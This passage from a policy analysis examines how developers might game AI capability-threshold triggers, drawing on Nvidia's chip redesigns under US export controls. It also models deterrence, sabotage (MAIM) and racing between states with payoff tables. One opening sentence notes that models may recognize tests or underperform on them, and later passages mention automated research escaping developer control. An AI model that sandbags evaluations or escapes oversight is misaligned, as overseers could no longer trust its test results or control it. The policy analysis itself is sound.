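- **Lobbying over definitions.** The developer presses for a narrower meaning of "break-in" or "frontier model", either in the legislature or later at the agency that updates the test.

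Models may also recognize tests or underperform on them, whatever the developer intends.

A developer that stays below the threshold is gaming the trigger only if the danger grows anyway. The best-documented example comes from American chip controls.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. The rule covered two of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* described the A800 as otherwise essentially the same as the A100. An Nvidia spokesperson told the outlet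 that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

This was legal, but it defeated much of the rule's purpose. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that BIS thought such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS revised the rule on 17 October 2023, about a year after issuing it. It dropped link speed and instead restricted any data-center chip that met either of two conditions:

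- a processing score of at least 4,800, which reflects how many operations the chip performs per second
- a processing score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, where density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres

BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it had designed the density limit to "preempt future workarounds". It also created a notification zone below the two limits, covering data-center chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping these chips to China, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

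Nvidia announced three new chips for China the next month. The table uses the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

| Chip | Processing score | Density | Limit it narrowly missed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 2.2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 | 3.5% |

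All three chips fell just outside the notification zone, so on these figures Nvidia didn't even have to give notice before shipping them.

The revision had some effect, because the H20's processing score was less than half the main limit. But Nvidia gave the chip fast memory, which BIS had not limited. Memory speed matters most for running a trained model, so the H20 remained valuable. Customers could also combine many permitted chips into a powerful system. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* alleged that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of separate limits on supercomputers.

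On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. Link speed was therefore a criterion again, 18 months after BIS had dropped it. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

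Nvidia announced chips below the 2023 limits within about a month, but the government took a year to respond to the A800 and H800 and nearly 18 months to the H20. An institute that updated its test of AI models only once a year could fall behind developers in the same way.

The limits then changed for political reasons. In August 2025 BIS approved H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds going to the government. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). JD Supra reports that the payment is 25% and that BIS changed its policy in January 2026 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for this for months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping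 US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia thus gained permission through lobbying to sell a chip that it would have had to make much weaker to fit the old limits.

A good capability test should be harder to design around than a chip limit. A model that breaks into only two realistic systems is probably worse at hacking than one that breaks into five, whereas the A800's slower links hardly reduced its value. But the test covers only some kinds of attack. If none of the ten systems requires a model to trick an employee into revealing a password, a developer could improve that skill without setting off the trigger, just as Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory, which the chip limits did not cover.

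### Claiming a crossing that didn't happen

A developer could gain if a trigger wrongly fired on a competitor's model. Suppose two developers each earn $4 billion in 90 days from similar models. If an order removes one model from the market, the other developer could gain up to $4 billion in sales. Each therefore has a reason to send the institute alarming but misleading results about the other's model. Each could also lobby for a threshold that its own model would narrowly avoid.

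Public money creates a similar incentive. If a trigger released emergency funds to repair software, security contractors would profit and government agencies would get larger budgets. A developer might even exaggerate its model's abilities if it expected a mobilization to bring it government contracts, cheap electricity or protection from competitors.

The institute can guard against this by treating outside claims only as a reason to test, and by running the same test on the accuser's model. For large payments or severe restrictions, a second institute could repeat the test. A law could also punish people who knowingly submit false evidence, but it should not punish honest mistakes, because an engineer who suspects that a model is dangerous might then wait for certainty before warning anyone.

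### Countermeasures and their costs

| Way of gaming the trigger | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping just below the threshold | Use several measures at once and require notice when a model comes close | The rule becomes complicated and catches some harmless models |
| Weak testing | Have outside testers run the decisive test with full access | Testers need money and staff, and wider access makes secrets easier to steal |
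| Splitting a system | Test the strongest system the developer can assemble | Testers can't try every combination |
| Delaying disclosure | Set reporting dates, protect whistleblowers and fine late reports | Officials have to investigate false reports, and some employees may leak trade secrets |
| Lobbying over definitions | Apply any loosening of the test only to models that start training later | Harmless models remain restricted if the old test was too strict |
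| Claiming a false crossing | Repeat the test and punish knowingly false evidence | The government acts later, and some honest people may hesitate to report |

In the chip rules, each added measure protected harmless products but created another definition for lawyers to dispute. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the limit on processing scores to 1,600, but that alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips. BIS therefore added the density limit and a criterion for whether a company had "designed or marketed" a chip for data centers.

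Tech Policy Press reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would automatically deny export licences for new chips that "approach" the performance thresholds. This would probably have stopped the H20, but "approach" needs a definition. If officials set it at 90% of the limit, designers would aim for 89%, while leaving it vague would make companies guess which products they can sell.

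BIS has dealt with splitting more successfully. Since 2022 it has counted the combined processing power of all the chips on a circuit board, so a manufacturer can't avoid the limit by putting several weaker chips side by side. An AI testing institute could similarly test a developer's models together, with the tools and number of copies that customers could use.

Companies can also avoid restrictions by splitting themselves up. After BIS restricted the Chinese technology company Huawei, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred some research teams and advanced technology with it. BIS did not extend the restrictions to Honor, so Honor could work with American suppliers again. A capability trigger should therefore cover a developer's affiliates, its successors and anyone who acquires the model.

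Closing even a well-known gap can take years. In 2023 CSET expected BIS to address foreign companies' remote use of restricted chips within about a year. BIS did so in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that use restricted chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

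Penalties work only if they are large compared with the gain from cheating and the chance of getting caught. Let *G* be a developer's gain from hiding a crossing, *q* the chance that officials discover it and *F* the fine. The developer loses by cheating, on average, when

*q* × *F* > *G*

In the earlier example, an order cost a developer $1.5 billion, so hiding a crossing would save it that much. If officials would discover 30% of hidden crossings, the fine must exceed $5 billion to deter hiding. If protected whistleblowers raised that share to 60%, a fine of just over $2.5 billion would be enough. At the July FRONTIER bill's maximum of $10 million a day, a single violation would have to continue for 250 days before the fine reached $2.5 billion.

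Better detection allows smaller, more believable fines. IFP recommends that Congress include whistleblower protection in a law on transparency about automated AI research. This protection would help most with models that developers keep inside the company, because few people other than employees know about them.

### A promise to mobilize against a rival

A government might deter a rival state by promising to mobilize its own AI resources, since fines can't deter a foreign government. For example, country A could promise to direct its chips, money and researchers into AI development if country B's developers cross a threshold for automated AI research. B could then hold back, or cross the threshold openly or in secret.

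The following payoffs are invented. Crossing the threshold is worth 4 points to B if A doesn't respond. Secrecy costs B 2 points because hidden data centers are slower and more expensive. If B holds back and A crosses anyway, B loses 10 points. Let *M* be the damage that A's mobilization does to B, *d* the chance that A detects a secret crossing, and *r* the chance that A crosses even if B holds back. B's expected payoffs are then

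hold back = −10*r*

cross openly = 4 − *M*

cross in secret = 4 − 2 − *d* × *M*

| Situation | *M* | *d* | *r* | Hold back | Cross openly | Cross in secret | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat and good monitoring | 10 | 90% | 10% | −1 | −6 | −7 | Hold back |
| Strong threat but poor monitoring | 10 | 20% | 10% | −1 | −6 | 0 | Cross in secret |
| Weak threat | 3 | 90% | 10% | −1 | 1 | −0.7 | Cross openly |
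| B expects A to cross anyway | 10 | 90% | 80% | −8 | −6 | −7 | Cross openly |

With the strong threat and a 10% chance that A crosses anyway, the promise deters B if A would detect more than 30% of secret crossings. Below that level, the promise only leads B to do the work in secret. That may be worse than no promise, because A knows less about B's models and the two countries' scientists have fewer chances to discuss safety.

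B also has to believe A's promise to mobilize. If B thinks A is less than 50% likely to mobilize, B does better to cross the threshold openly. A promise to mobilize is probably easier to believe than a promise to pause, since a country that has just learned of a rival's breakthrough will want to catch up.

But B must also believe that holding back will protect it, as Miller argued about sanctions. If A's intelligence is so poor that it would mobilize by mistake more than half the time, B is again better off crossing openly.

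The last row, where B expects A to cross anyway, is the hardest to escape because A's preparations can cause it. To make its promise believable, A might build data centers, recruit researchers and draft emergency powers. B's officials could easily take these as signs that A plans to cross whatever B does, which raises *r*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that a country that races toward artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work) can convince its opponent that it has to race too. They saw no such race at the time. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open.

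### Stockpiling and self-reliance

A rival that expects a trigger to cut off its supply of chips can buy more of them before the trigger fires. The Congressional Research Service thinks American export controls have given Chinese companies this opportunity. BIS takes time to write its rules, during which companies may notice new limits coming. It also sometimes issues general licences that let sales continue for a while after a rule takes effect. China's competition authority has also required Nvidia since 2020 to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its AI chips.

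The evidence that Chinese companies used this opportunity is weaker. BIS announced the 2023 revision 30 days before it was due to take effect, and CSET expected Chinese companies to rely partly on chips they had already imported. Nvidia's $4.6 billion in H20 sales came just before the 2025 licence requirement. But none of this shows how many more chips companies bought because they expected new limits.

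A published trigger could give a rival even more warning, because foreign governments could watch test scores approach the threshold. Suppose a country normally buys 50,000 chips a month and doubles its orders for six months before exports stop. It would have 300,000 extra chips, enough to cover another six months of normal purchases. A legislature could prevent this by capping orders once a model nears the threshold, but chip makers would then lose sales even if no model ever crossed it.

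AsiaOne reports that Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, although several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

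China is also making more of its own chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies would hold 50% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026. China adopted a national plan for its chip industry in 2014, so American controls are not the only cause. The less China depends on American chips, the less a threat to cut them off can achieve. In the game, this lowers *M* and could turn a strong threat into a weak one.

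### The threat of sabotage

A rival might also attack the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI. Their concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Expecting this should deter every state from trying to build superintelligence alone.

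Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a crash AI programme like the Manhattan Project because it would alarm rivals and invite sabotage. They also doubt that countries would pause when a model failed a hazard test, because armed forces want some of the dangerous abilities it tests for, such as hacking, and each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

If they are right, a published promise to mobilize is risky. A rival that believed the promise would have a reason to attack A's data centers before the mobilization made A stronger. China could likewise use a public certificate that an American model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research to decide when to act. A government might therefore publish the threshold but delay publishing a result, though the delay would somewhat weaken public oversight.

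Critics question whether states could observe a rival's AI progress well enough for the threat to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. METR had difficulty measuring automated research even with Anthropic's cooperation, which supports this argument. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), however, points out that governments could deliberately make their projects easier to observe and sabotage to keep the standoff stable. But doing so would also make their data centers easier targets for terrorists and criminals.

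*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the sabotage strategy also assumes there is a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent superintelligence. That level is essentially a capability threshold with a buffer, so the strategy depends on the same measurements as a trigger does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that sabotage could delay AI progress but could hardly halt it permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on one large data center. If AI systems also helped defenders repair software and detect intruders, cyberattacks and covert sabotage might stop working. A rival could then attack only with missiles, and might hit the wrong building if the other side had hidden its project. The researchers still don't reject deterrence entirely, because it could buy time for safety work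 and an open race might be just as likely to lead to war.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the strategy by arguing that the most plausible path to dominance is AI research with no human involvement, which could quickly widen a lead of a few months. The dispute depends largely on how much automated research speeds up progress, which nobody can yet measure well.

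Two proposals from RAND researchers would reduce the pressure to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, so that a country can survive a rival's breakthrough or attack without racing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and assurances alongside resilience. In the game, resilience would reduce the 10 points B loses if A gets ahead, so B would have less reason to cross out of fear. It also makes mobilizing to repair software and protect power grids a safer response to a crossing than mobilizing to build stronger AI.

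### Triggers that bind one country

A trigger that applies only to American developers could shrink the United States' lead, and how much depends on the action it sets off. A halt to training, such as MacAskill's one-month pause, shrinks the lead if Chinese developers keep training. A 90-day bar on release, like the one in the cyber trigger, lets developers keep improving their models. They lose sales and customer feedback, but their technical lead may hardly shrink.

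A ban on release could even protect the lead, because it would prevent distillation, in which competitors train their own models on a released model's answers. They could still steal the model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels, while protection against the most capable states requires the fourth or fifth. A government that holds a model back should therefore also help secure it.

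IFP recommends extending the American lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and by acting against distillation. A longer lead would give the United States more time to deal with the risks of automated research. But tighter controls may lead China to stockpile chips or make more of its own, so the extra time could be shorter than planners expect.

A matching commitment, in which each country promises to hold back as long as the other does, would protect the lead more directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare two views of the choice between racing and holding back. The first column of payoffs shows how people who favour racing see it. The second shows Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision, which allows for greater danger and a smaller prize.

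| What the two countries do | Country A's payoff if racing pays well | Country A's payoff after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| B races alone | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is no longer true after the revision, because A gains nothing by racing alone. But A also loses nothing by racing alone, and it does better by racing if B races. With these numbers, even a slight suspicion that B will race would lead A to race.

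A matching commitment removes that weakness. Suppose each country holds back unless it detects the other racing, and let *q* be the chance of detection. A country that cheats expects 4 − 2*q* points in the first version and 3 − 2*q* in the revised one, compared with 3 points for holding back. Cheating therefore scores worse than holding back in the first version if detection is more than 50% likely, and in the revised version if there is any chance of detection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the ranking of their numbers means much, so these percentages are illustrative. But countries seem to need less monitoring when both consider racing dangerous.

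Governments are more likely to agree on mutual pauses for some abilities than for others. A state gains a weapon when its models become better at hacking, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' doubts about such pauses. Automated research that escapes its developers' control would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, so both have a reason to hold back, but automated research is much harder to verify. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare methods of verification, and that intelligence agencies find ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help.

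The cyber trigger depends less on a matching promise from China, because barring a dangerous American model can prevent attacks whatever China does, at least until an equally capable open model appears. A national pause depends much more on China's response. Its drafters could write it to lapse after 30 days unless China had verifiably paused too, but China could then end the American pause by refusing to join.
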